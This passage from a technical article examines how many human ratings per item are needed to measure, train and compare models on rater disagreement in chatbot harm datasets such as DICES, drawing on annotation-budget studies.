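Those 19 people were part of a larger repetition. In each round, 96 raters from India and the United States gave about 40 ratings to each of the 990 conversations that became DICES-990. In the second round, about a quarter of the conversations had 15 to 25 votes on each side. Aroyo and colleagues found that raters in the United States agreed more with one another than with raters in India. Adding more Americans to an American pool would therefore have made the shares more precise without bringing them closer to what Indian raters think. Differences between the two platforms used to recruit raters were not statistically significant.

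Homan and colleagues fitted a model that compares the two rounds. After adjustment for race, gender, age and education, the second round was slightly more lenient, by about a fifth of the standard deviation between raters. Two random groups of 96 raters from the same population would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The model's 95% interval excludes zero, but it is probably narrow because some people rated in both rounds, so the estimate may mostly reflect a change in how those people rated. The second round also balanced raters from the two countries for each conversation, which the first did not. The second round's results are reassuring about the overall harm rate, but comparing the rounds can't isolate the effect of changing the rater pool.

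Experts and crowds can differ much more. All 350 conversations in DICES-350 also have a label from in-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters. Aroyo and colleagues report that the expert label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse. With over 100 ratings per conversation, sampling error could explain only the cases where the crowd was almost evenly split. A company needs expert labels to check whether its model follows company policy and crowd ratings to learn how users react.

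A subgroup's share depends only on the ratings from that subgroup. In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 59% called it unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate disagreement, so it probably isn't typical. The Wilson interval for Black raters runs from 49% to 84% because K for that group is only 23. To measure an evenly split opinion to within 10 points in a group that makes up 10% of the pool, a project needs 96 raters from that group, which means drawing about 960 raters at random or recruiting 96 from the group directly. In simulations with 10% careless raters, Ivey and colleagues found that their method needed more ratings per item to recover the views of smaller groups.

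Deliberately over-recruiting a group changes the pooled share of harm labels. The recruitment target for DICES-350 was equal numbers from four ethnic groups, so its overall percentages don't describe the American public. A project can correct for this by weighting each group's share by the group's size in the population. The correction covers only the characteristics the project recorded, and it can't help if people who take rating jobs judge harm differently from others of the same age and background.

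### What the question asks

A population's label distribution depends on the question raters are asked. One set of questions in DICES asks whether a conversation could "directly facilitate serious and immediate harm to individuals, groups or animals". A rater might call the dog conversation harmful but answer "no" to this question because the chatbot gave no dose and suggested talking to the neighbour. Another question asks whether the chatbot engages in or downplays a controversial topic, and a "yes" counts as "unsafe" even if the rater sees no danger to anyone.

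The number of questions also affects this error, and DICES-990 asked 24 instead of 16. If 1% of answers are a mistaken "yes", the eight extra questions raise the share of "unsafe" verdicts on harmless conversations from 15% to 21%. Any difference between the two datasets' overall rates would therefore partly reflect the number of questions.

A small pilot can show how much the wording matters. Suppose 40 people rate 100 items, with 20 people using each wording. With the variances used earlier, the difference between the two harm rates has a 95% margin of error of 9 points, mostly because one group may be stricter than the other. If each group instead uses one wording for half of the items and the other wording for the rest, with the halves reversed for the second group, the difference in strictness cancels and the margin falls to under 3 points. This assumes that using one wording doesn't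 affect how people answer the other.

Raters may interpret the same question differently even when they have detailed instructions. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute practice session, the psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses concerning hallucinations or suicidal thoughts than about those concerning attention disorders.

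Reliability was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", on which one psychiatrist's average was 3.8 and another's was 2.1. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses and explained in an interview that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI. The more lenient one was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. If only one of them had rated the responses, the average would have been 2.1 or 3.8, depending on which one it was, and rating thousands more responses would hardly have changed it.

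Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies, and that neither averaging nor a larger pool can resolve the difference. More raters would help show how common each view is among psychiatrists, which three people are too few to do. Each psychiatrist rated every response only once, so the study can't separate stable differences from inconsistency. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the ratings of about 42 psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.8 on boundaries. That average would be repeatable, but it would still combine ratings from psychiatrists who require a disclaimer with ratings from those who don't.

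Part of this dispute looks like a problem with the question. If the form asked whether a response states that it comes from an AI, the two psychiatrists would probably agree, because that is a matter of fact. Whether the response should state it is a policy question. A project could ask raters the factual question, which needs only a few ratings, and either decide the policy itself or ask a much larger group about it once, instead of paying raters to judge it again on all 360 responses.

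## Raters needed to train a model on label distributions

A model trained on label distributions predicts how raters would divide over a conversation that nobody has rated. Training it can take fewer ratings per item than measuring a single item's distribution does, because the model pools evidence from similar items. Suppose a training set contains 100 conversations much like the one about the barking dog, each with five ratings and a true "harmful" share of 60%. An estimate of one conversation's share from its five ratings has a standard error of 22 percentage points. If the model treats the 100 conversations alike, it fits their average, which comes from 500 ratings and has a standard error of about 2 points.

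Pooling has limits. If 90% of people object to one of those conversations and 30% to another, the model can learn the difference only from text features that recur elsewhere in the training set. A large network can also memorize each item's observed shares, including their sampling error, in which case it pools very little.

### Soft-label training and its loss

A classifier gives each label a probability, and soft-label training pushes these probabilities towards the observed shares. The loss, which training tries to make small, is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed shares h and the model's probabilities q:

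KL(h‖q) = Σ h · ln(h / q), summed over the labels

KL divergence is zero when the model's predicted distribution matches the raters' distribution, and it grows quickly when the model assigns little probability to a label that raters choose. For an item that splits 60–40, the KL divergence is 0.10 for a prediction of 80–20, 0.31 for 90–10 and 1.18 for 99–1.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) explain in *Same Target, Different Basins* why sampling errors tend to cancel. Each training step adjusts the model's scores for the labels in proportion to the gap between h and q. If one item's sample overstates the "harmful" share by 20 points and a similar item's sample understates it by 20, the two adjustments offset each other. This holds even with one rating per item, because the loss averaged over possible raters differs from the loss on the full distribution only by a constant that the model can't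 affect. Few ratings per item therefore make training noisier without pulling it towards the wrong shares, and the noise averages out with enough items.

KL divergence on unseen items also serves as a test score. Entropy correlation, the correlation between the entropies H(q) and H(h) over the test items, penalizes overconfidence less. A model that is overconfident on every item can still score well if it ranks the items correctly by entropy.

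### Kohli's experiment with 3 to 100 ratings

Kohli took 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 ratings per pair, and used 2,179 for training, 467 to decide when to stop training and 467 for the test. The model was DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter language model that already had some training in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each number of ratings K, Kohli drew K ratings per training pair and trained the model on the share of ratings each label received. Kohli did this 25 times per K, combining five random starts of the model with five random draws of raters. Training on the shares from all 100 ratings improved on training on majority labels, and the percentages below show how much of that improvement each K achieved.

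| Training labels | KL divergence | Gain in KL | Entropy correlation | Gain in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 ratings | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 ratings | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 ratings | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 ratings | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 ratings | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 ratings | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

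Kohli concludes that about 10 ratings per item are enough to match the label shares well, while ranking items by disagreement takes 20 to 50. These thresholds are approximate, since the gain in KL first passed 90% at 10 ratings for three of the five random starts and at 20 for the other two. With a larger model, RoBERTa-large, 10 ratings gave 93% of the gain in KL but only 61% of the gain in entropy correlation.

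The pattern also appeared in harm ratings. On DICES-990, with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", three ratings per conversation brought 90% of the gain in KL and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation. Twenty ratings brought 97% and 90%. Kohli calls this replication exploratory because it differs from the main experiment in several ways, any of which could change the curve: the task, the number of labels, the size of the rater pool, the number of items, the model's lack of earlier training on a similar task, and the balance of labels ("unsafe" had the majority in 83.5% of conversations). The full gain was measured in a single run with 58 ratings per conversation, which reached an entropy correlation of 0.771, versus an average of 0.747 at 50 ratings. If the gain were measured at 50 ratings instead, three ratings would bring 67% of the gain in entropy correlation.

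### Why the match to the shares levels off first

Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few raters estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the shares of the less popular labels, which three raters often don't choose at all. In ChaosNLI, the entropy of three ratings correlates at 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten ratings and 0.85 for twenty.

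Kohli's control experiment also suggests that part of the KL improvement from soft labels comes from making the model less confident. Label smoothing is a standard way to do this without collecting more ratings. It takes a fraction α of the probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With three labels and α = 0.2, every target becomes 0.87 for the majority label and 0.07 for each of the others. Kohli tried five values of α. The best reduced KL from 0.226 to 0.175, while soft labels from 100 raters reduced it to 0.136. Smoothing therefore achieved 57% of the gain without using any information about which items divide people. It barely changed entropy correlation, which stayed between 0.446 and 0.489, while soft labels reached 0.643.

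So most of the early gain in KL probably comes from correcting overconfidence, which takes very little information about individual items. If the baseline is the best smoothed model instead of the majority-label model, three ratings bring about 52% of the remaining gain in KL, ten bring 78% and twenty bring 88%. For entropy correlation, the figures are 49%, 73% and 88%, so the difference between the two measures nearly disappears. These percentages combine two sets of runs whose baselines differ slightly, so they could be off by several points. Even so, the 81% at three ratings isn't good evidence that three raters teach a model most of what there is to know about disagreement.

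At α = 0.5, smoothing matched the most contested third of the items better than soft labels did (KL of 0.143 against 0.167), but it did worse on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121) because it made the model's predictions less certain on every item. An average over all items doesn't show this difference.

### Getting more from few ratings

Adding imaginary ratings to each item helps with KL. Kohli tested Dirichlet smoothing, which adds the same number of imaginary ratings for every label. A third of a rating for each of the three labels worked best. With 10 real ratings per item, this lowered KL from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the 0.136 that 100 ratings gave in the same series of runs, probably mainly because no label's share was exactly zero after smoothing. Entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and stayed below the 0.640 for 100 ratings.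 With only three real ratings per item, adding one imaginary rating per label made both measures worse.

How the ratings are presented during training may also matter. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared soft labels with showing the model one randomly chosen rating per item on each pass through the data, using CIFAR-10H, which has human label distributions for 10,000 small images. With five ratings per image, the loss on unseen images was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.560 for single ratings. Doubling the number of raters reduced the soft-label loss only to 0.579. Single ratings did better at 5, 10, 25 and 50 ratings per image, but with five runs per setting, none of the differences is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With the full label distributions, the two methods did equally well. Changing the label on each pass may make it harder for the network to memorize a distribution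 estimated from few ratings. A pretrained language model might benefit less than this image model, which was trained from scratch.

The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates one true label per item, is a poor choice for preparing data for soft-label training. Kohli applied it to 10 ratings per conversation from DICES-350. The resulting distributions had a KL divergence of 4.29 from those of the full rater pool, compared with 0.32 for the raw shares. The method assigned more than 99% probability to a single label for 98% of the conversations, which removed the disagreement that the model was supposed to learn.

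### Trading items for ratings in training

Kohli's curves hold the 2,179 training pairs fixed, so a run with 100 ratings per pair uses 33 times as many ratings as one with three. They don't show whether a project with a fixed budget should rate more items instead of collecting more ratings per item. They also don't count the ratings on the 467 pairs used to decide when to stop training. Those pairs kept all 100 ratings at every K, for a total of 46,700, seven times as many as the training set has at K = 3. The effect on the results may be small, because these ratings were only used to choose among versions of the same model, but a real project would have to manage with fewer.

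In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) compared single and repeated ratings while keeping the total number of ratings the same. They started with 150,000 sentence pairs rated once, then replaced 10,000 of them with 1,000 pairs rated ten times. On the more contested of two test sets, KL fell from 0.753 to 0.183, and accuracy against the majority of 100 raters rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. With a total of 15,000 ratings, the same swap still reduced KL on both test sets. But on the less contested one, accuracy against the original five-rater labels fell from 66.8% to 62.4%, possibly because the model saw too few different pairs.

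These results overstate the value of repeated ratings. The pairs with ten ratings came from ChaosNLI, like the test pairs, while the single ratings came from the much larger original datasets, where disputed pairs are less common. The swap therefore also trained the model on the kind of item in the test. A simpler method also achieved much of the reduction in KL. In another comparison on the more contested set, rescaling the model's confidence with a single number reduced KL from 0.799 to 0.324, while training on the pairs with ten ratings reduced it to 0.179. Like label smoothing, the rescaling did not change accuracy.

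A smaller test avoids the problem of mixed sources. Zhang and colleagues kept the total number of extra ratings constant and gave each ChaosNLI pair 5, 10 or 20 of them, using proportionally fewer pairs when each got more ratings. The results hardly changed, and they reached the same conclusion in a follow-up, *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021). They counted the cost of ratings but not of items, so a project that also pays for each item could save money by collecting more ratings on fewer items, at least within that range.

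Training sets for harm tend to be larger than Kohli's but have few ratings per item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) trained a model with the KL loss on HateXplain, which has 20,148 posts with three ratings each. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) used three collections about offensiveness, hate and toxicity, with roughly 4, 11 and 5 ratings per item. It dropped items with fewer than three ratings from the first collection to make the distributions reliable, although three raters measure an evenly split share only to within about 57 percentage points. This imprecision is a serious problem for testing but less of one for training, which can pool the first collection's 35,800 items.

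### The noise ceiling

A test set with few ratings per item limits how well any model can score. Even a model that predicted every population share exactly would not match the observed shares, because those contain sampling error. The highest expected correlation with the observed shares, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of the reliability, √(K/(K + A)), where K is the number of ratings per item and A is the number at which reliability reaches one half.

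Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, estimated the highest correlation a model could reach given the noise in its test ratings. They used 494 street photographs that people had rated for how safe they would feel there, with a mean of 7.4 ratings per image and a median of five. They split each image's ratings into two halves, correlated the halves and applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which gave a reliability of 0.525. That implies a ceiling of 0.72, although the paper prints 0.737. Their model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, or about 36% of the ceiling, so most of its shortfall from a perfect correlation came from the model rather than from noise in the ratings. They estimate that the ceiling would be 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The same model would therefore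 score higher when tested against twenty raters per image than against five.

KL divergence has a floor instead of a ceiling. On average,

measured KL = KL to the population's shares + (M − 1)/(2K)

approximately, for M labels. The last term is the amount by which K ratings understate entropy. Kohli's results allow a check. In one test, the models learned from 80 of the 100 raters and Kohli scored them against the other 20. With three labels, moving from 100 test raters to 20 should add 0.04 to every model's KL. The soft-label model went from 0.136 to 0.171 and the best smoothed model from 0.175 to 0.212, so they rose by 0.035 and 0.037. Soft labels kept their lead, which suggests that it didn't come from training and testing on the same people.

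The table shows the limits for a perfect model. The correlation limits use the value of A fitted to DICES, and the KL divergence limits use two labels.

| Ratings per test item | Highest expected correlation with the "unsafe" share | Lowest expected KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.005 |

With five ratings per test item, even an almost perfect model could have a KL of 0.12. A project can therefore train on many items with a few ratings each, but should keep a smaller test set with many more ratings per item. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that accuracy ceilings calculated from the entropy of the ratings are biased when ratings are few. The entropy then comes out too low, so people appear to agree more than they do and the ceiling looks too high.

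### Survey equivalence

*Survey Equivalence* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) converts a model's score into a number of raters. The score alone, such as a correlation of 0.6 or a KL of 0.14, means little to someone deciding whether to use a model in place of raters. The method sets aside one rater's answer for each item, predicts it from the answers of k other raters, and repeats this for increasing k. The model predicts the same set-aside answers. Its survey equivalence is the smallest k at which the raters' combined answers predict as well as the model does. A value of 4.77 means the model does as well as asking five people about 77% of the items and four about the rest.

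Predicting a single rater's answer avoids the noise ceiling, because the model and the groups of raters are tested against the same unpredictable answer. It also needs only K ratings per item to test groups of up to K − 1 raters.

The result depends on how the raters' answers are combined. If they are combined as raw shares and scored by squared error, k raters have an expected error of D/k, summed over the labels, where D is the disagreement rate. A model's equivalent number of raters is then D divided by its squared error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used this method on a panel of 32 language models that labelled items from three ChaosNLI tasks. The panel's shares were as accurate as those of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human raters. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would reach only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models make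 similar mistakes.

A model can easily beat raters' raw shares when items differ little. Under the fit to DICES, a model with a typical error of 10 points in the "unsafe" share would equal 19 raters, but a model that predicted the dataset average for every conversation would still equal nearly nine. If the raters' shares are first shrunk towards that average, the figures fall to 10 and zero. Resnick and colleagues recommend a combination of this kind and prove that it gives the lowest possible survey equivalence when cross-entropy is the score. This comparison is fairer because a project that pays for ratings can shrink the shares at no extra cost.

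Kohli's figures for DICES-990 allow a rough comparison between a trained model and fresh raters at finding contested conversations. The entropy of five ratings correlates at 0.55 with that of the full pool, rising to 0.71 with ten ratings and 0.86 with twenty. The model trained on three ratings per conversation reached 0.645 on conversations it had never seen, which puts it between five and ten fresh raters. Training on 58 ratings per conversation raised this to 0.771, between ten and twenty raters. The comparison is approximate because the rater and model figures come from separate analyses, and it applies only to new conversations that resemble those in DICES.

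## Raters needed to compare two models on a fixed budget

Suppose a team has two models that predict how raters would judge a conversation, and enough money for 1,000 ratings to find out which predicts better. It could buy one rating for each of 1,000 conversations, ten for each of 100, or a hundred for each of ten. Korn and Welty say reliable results often take more than 10 raters per item, and in some of the simulations behind their advice, 100 or more works best. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that one rating per item is best. Both findings can be right because the two studies score the models differently.

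### How the simulations work

No dataset has enough ratings on enough items to try every split of a budget, so researchers simulate the ratings. Homan and colleagues do this for numerical scores in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, and Pandita and colleagues adapt the method to labels in *Forest vs Tree*. The steps are:

1. Choose N, K, a metric, and an amount of degradation, ε.
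2. Draw N items and K human ratings of each from distributions fitted to a real dataset.
3. Draw K outputs per item for model A from the same distributions, so that A reproduces the raters' shares perfectly apart from sampling error.
4. Distort the distributions by ε and draw K outputs per item for model B.
5. Score both models against the human ratings and record the difference.
6. Repeat this many times. Then do the same with the two models' distributions mixed at random, so that neither model is better, to see what differences chance produces.
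7. Calculate how often a chance difference is at least as large as a real one. This is the average p-value. The required budget is the smallest N × K that brings it below 0.05.

The simplest case, with one rating and one output per item, can be checked by hand. In *Forest vs Tree*, model B's shares are a mixture of the true shares, with weight 1 − ε, and random shares, with weight ε. A's accuracy is the chance that two raters agree, which is 63.5% under the fit to the Stanford toxicity data. At ε = 0.3, 30% of B's outputs are in effect random and match the rating half the time, so B's accuracy is 0.7 × 63.5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 59.5%. With 2,500 comments, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 1.3 points and the average p-value is 0.012, the same value Pandita and colleagues report.

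By the same arithmetic, an average p-value of 0.05 would take about 1,300 comments here. The paper lists 2,500 because that was the next budget simulated after 1,000. At an average p-value of 0.05, a single test at the 5% level would find the difference only about 75% of the time, and raising that to 90% takes nearly 60% more ratings. A 1-point gap would take about 16 times as many comments as a 4-point gap.

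### Budgets for scores and for labels

Homan and colleagues fitted their simulator to seven datasets: the Stanford toxicity comments, the MultiDomain tweets, tweets about Brexit rated for hate speech (HS-Brexit), conversations with chatbots rated for abuse (ConvAbuse), Arabic tweets rated for misogyny (ArMIS), the Measuring Hate Speech comments, and Amazon product reviews. The simulator draws a mean and a spread for each item, then draws K scores from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. It moves any score that falls outside the scale to the nearest end. For Model B, it shifts each item's mean by a random amount of up to ε in either direction. None of the datasets has enough ratings per item to show whether a normal distribution is the right choice.

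The table gives the smallest budget at which the models could be separated by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean score and the raters' mean score. The number in brackets is the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Smaller values of K may also have separated the models at that budget.

| Dataset | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 10,000 (100) | 2,000 (100) | 500 (50) |
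| MultiDomain | 100,000 (100) | 20,000 (100) | 2,500 (50) |
| HS-Brexit | not reached | 100,000 (100) | 10,000 (100) |
| ConvAbuse | 40,000 (100) | 10,000 (100) | 2,000 (50) |
| ArMIS | 100,000 (100) | 20,000 (100) | 4,000 (100) |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 20,000 (100) | 4,000 (10) | 200 (1) |
| Amazon reviews | 40,000 (100) | 4,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) |

Halving the difference between the models usually multiplied the required budget by 4 to 10. Real test sets are often far too small by this standard. ArMIS, for example, has 964 tweets with three ratings each, or about 2,900 ratings, while the simulation needed 20,000 at ε = 0.1.

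Homan and colleagues also measured wins, the share of items on which A's mean score is closer than B's to the raters' mean. Wins never required a smaller budget than mean absolute error and sometimes required four times as much. They conclude that wins work better with more items and fewer ratings per item, but their results support this only when the models differ a lot. At ε = 0.1, where the models differ less, K = 100 ratings per item gave the lowest p-value for wins on six of the seven datasets.

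The amount of data needed also depends on how the test treats the ratings. On the toxicity data, a test that resampled both the items and the ratings within each item needed less data to reach 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting the difference) than tests that average each item's ratings first.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues used three harm datasets and two sets of labels for tweets about jobs. They scored the models by accuracy, total variation, wins (based on total variation) and KL divergence. For the harm datasets at ε = 0.3, the first preprint gives the following budgets, written here as items × ratings per item:

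| Metric | Stanford toxicity | DICES | D3code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,500 × 1 | 1,000 × 1 | 1,250 × 2 |
| Total variation | 8 × 120 | 6 × 80 | 7 × 140 |
| Wins | 2,500 × 1 | 50 × 20 | 42 × 60 |
| KL divergence | 5 × 200 | 3 × 300 | 10 × 100 |

According to the abstract of the published version, Pandita and colleagues needed at most 1,000 ratings on at least one metric for every dataset, and these smallest budgets almost always had K above 10. The result is limited because it relies on the best metric for each dataset and because ε = 0.3 is a large degradation. Korn and Welty generalize this result, suggesting about 1,000 ratings in total, with more items if the aim is to match the majority vote and more raters if it is to match the range of opinion. They add that a poor split between items and raters can give unreliable conclusions even on a larger budget.

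### When the same people rate many items

Both simulators draw every rating independently, as if nobody rated more than one item. In their May 2026 study, Pandita and colleagues instead resampled real ratings, with replacement, in three ways:

- S1 draws items and then one set of K raters who judge all of them. This matches the crossed design of DICES-350.
- S2 draws K raters separately for each item and ignores who they are.
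- S3 draws batches of items and then K raters for each batch. This matches the toxicity data, in which the same people rated batches of 20 comments.

Each simulated model consists of another draw of raters, made in the same way. Model B's responses then have a fraction ε changed at random. The study tried K up to 100 and budgets up to 50,000 ratings. For DICES, the smallest sufficient budgets and their best K were:

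| Metric | S1, ε = 0.3 | S2, ε = 0.3 | S1, ε = 0.2 | S2, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (40) | 2,500 (100) | 1,000 (80) |
| Wins | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 5,000 (100) | 2,500 (100) |
| KL divergence | 2,500 (100) | 2,500 (100) | 25,000 (100) | 10,000 (100) |
| Accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) | not reached | 25,000 (20) |

At ε = 0.3, the choice between S1 and S2 hardly changes the budgets. At ε = 0.2, S1 often needs at least twice as many ratings, and accuracy does not separate the models even with 50,000 ratings. A budget of 1,000 is too small at this ε for every metric in the S1 column.

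S1 favours large K because adding items doesn't average out a fixed panel's strictness. At K = 1, one person's answers to all the conversations are the human standard and another person's answers stand in for model A, so the score depends heavily on how alike those two people are. The simulation probably overstates this problem on the model's side, since a real model's tendencies are constant, not redrawn from a pool of people.

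On the toxicity data, moving from S2 to S3 raised the budget from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. The best K for mean absolute error rose from 9 to 20, but the best K for accuracy stayed at 1.

The DICES figure for accuracy should be read with some caution. The study also reports recall, averaged over the labels and weighted by how often each occurs. Recall defined this way equals accuracy, because both count the items on which the model's label matches the raters' label. The two require the same budgets on the toxicity data, but on DICES, at ε = 0.3, recall requires 2,500 ratings and accuracy requires 5,000. The two calculations must therefore differ in some detail, perhaps in how they settle ties.

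### The proof that one rating is best

Dorner and Hardt study how to compare two binary classifiers. An item's true label is the one most of the rater population would choose, and the better classifier matches it more often. To choose between the classifiers, a team draws items at random, collects an odd number K of ratings for each, and picks the classifier that matches the majority label more often.

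Only items on which the classifiers differ affect the result. Each such item counts as +1 if the label favours the better classifier and −1 if it favours the worse one. If the better classifier leads by g in true accuracy and each label is correct with probability q, its expected lead on the test set is

(2q − 1) · g

Wrong labels shrink the lead without reversing it, as long as q, the probability that a label is correct, is above 0.5. Collecting three ratings per item makes the labels more accurate, which enlarges the lead by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), never more than 1.5. Using the same number of ratings to label three times as many items once each reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so single ratings are better for comparing the two models.

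For example, suppose two classifiers match the majority label on 80% and 85% of items, their errors are independent, and each rating gives the majority label 75% of the time. With 1,000 ratings in total, the better classifier scores higher about 93% of the time with one rater per item, 88% with three, 85% with five and 80% with 11.

This comparison of signal and error suggests the result but doesn't prove it, because it uses only the mean and the rough size of the random error. Dorner and Hardt complete the argument with Cramér's theorem, which gives the rate at which the chance of picking the wrong classifier falls as items are added. The result holds for sufficiently large budgets. For smaller ones, they checked almost five billion combinations of settings, with K at 3 and 11, and found no exception larger than about one part in a trillion.

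The theorem also covers classifiers whose errors are correlated with each other and with the raters' errors. But it needs labels to be at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. Harm ratings could easily break this condition. Suppose classifier A alone matches the majority on 12% of conversations, all of which split 55–45, and classifier B alone matches it on 6%, all of which split 90–10. A is 6 points more accurate. With single ratings, though, A's expected lead is

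0.12 × 0.10 − 0.06 × 0.80 = −0.036

B appears to be 3.6 points better, and adding conversations only makes this wrong ranking more certain. A's expected lead becomes positive only at about 45 ratings per conversation.

This ranking is wrong only if the team wants a 55–45 majority to count as much as a 90–10 majority. Accuracy on single ratings measures how often a classifier agrees with a randomly chosen person, and B agrees with more people than A does. The team should decide how to weight majorities before it chooses K.

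Dorner and Hardt list two other exceptions. Single ratings are a poor choice if items are expensive to obtain, or if the team needs to know a classifier's accuracy rather than just which classifier is better. In the example above, a classifier with a true accuracy of 85% would score only 67.5% against single ratings. Their proof covers two labels, and they leave three or more as an open problem. They also recommend collecting several ratings on a small sample first, to check that the question is clear and that raters choose the intended label more often than not.

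### Why the metric decides the split

The theorem and the simulations mostly agree on accuracy. *Forest vs Tree* found K = 1 or 2 best for accuracy on all three harm datasets, and K = 1 remained best on the toxicity data under S2 and S3. The exceptions are DICES and D3code in the resampling study.

Majority labels also hide the kind of error that these simulations introduce. If 60% of people call an item harmful and model B replaces 30% of its ratings with coin tosses, 57% of B's ratings will be harmful. With enough ratings and outputs, both models get the majority label right and the difference in their accuracy disappears. Pandita and colleagues illustrate this with 2,500 simulated ratings of toxicity comments. Model A beat model B on accuracy in 86% of simulations with one rating per comment (K = 1), 65% at K = 10 and 41% at K = 100. At K = 100 the budget covers only 25 comments, so ties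 are common, and they don't count as wins.

On total variation, A won 86% of the time at K = 1, 77% at K = 10, 82% at K = 100 and 87% at K = 250, so ten ratings per item did worse than either one or 250. The result at K = 1 is the same as for accuracy because the two metrics are equivalent when each item has one rating and one output.

An absolute distance combines sampling error with the model's own error. If raters overall split 60–40 on an item but a sample of five splits 80–20, a perfect model appears to be off by 20 points. Model B, whose true error is 10 points, may appear better or worse than it is, depending on the sample. As the number of raters per item (K) grows, sampling error shrinks and B's own error becomes easier to detect. Once sampling error is smaller than the difference between the models, more ratings per item add little and the team needs more items.

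Homan, Pandita and their colleagues strengthen this effect by drawing only K outputs from each model, which makes the models' shares as uncertain as the raters'. In practice, a team can often read a classifier's probabilities directly or draw hundreds of outputs for less than the price of one rating. The table shows how much this matters in an invented example where every item splits 60–40, model A's share is exactly right, and model B's is 10 points too high or too low at random. It gives model A's expected lead divided by its standard error, for 1,000 ratings. Higher is better, and 2.3 corresponds to an average p-value of 0.05.

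| Ratings per item | Absolute distance, K outputs per model | Absolute distance, exact model shares | Squared error, exact model shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

At K = 10, using exact model shares raises the result from 0.9 to 2.6, while using ten times as many raters per item on a tenth as many items raises it only to 2.1. A team should therefore remove the sampling error in its models' outputs before paying for more ratings per item.

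The last column scores the models by the squared difference between the predicted share and the observed share. Sampling error in the ratings adds the same expected amount to both models' scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is an average over ratings, so one rating per item works as well as a hundred. If B's errors varied from item to item, as they would in reality, one rating per item would be the best choice because it covers the most items. The logarithmic score that matches the KL loss behaves the same way when the team applies it to individual ratings. Comparing models on the full distribution therefore doesn't in itself require many ratings per item, although using absolute distances or KL divergence calculated from K outputs does.

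The same reasoning applies when people rate the models' own responses and the team compares average harm rates. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested it in machine translation, where human evaluation works the same way. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents, with three raters per translated document. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often a second study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. At equal cost, they recommend rating each document once over rating half as many documents twice.

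Riley and colleagues recommend even more strongly that one rater judge every system's translation of a given document, so that the rater's strictness affects all systems alike. A team comparing two chatbots can do the same by giving both responses to a prompt to the same person. Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks may have different sources of error. Trained translators working to detailed guidelines probably disagree less than the public does about harm, but when comparing averages, more disagreement wouldn't by itself make it better to rate an item twice than to rate a new one.

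### Ten conversations rated 100 times

A budget of 1,000 ratings with K = 100 covers 10 conversations. For the tweets about jobs, *Forest vs Tree* reports its lowest p-value for KL divergence at 500 ratings and K = 500, where all the ratings are of a single tweet. One tweet is too little evidence for choosing a model, and the simulation produces this result only because of the way model B errs.

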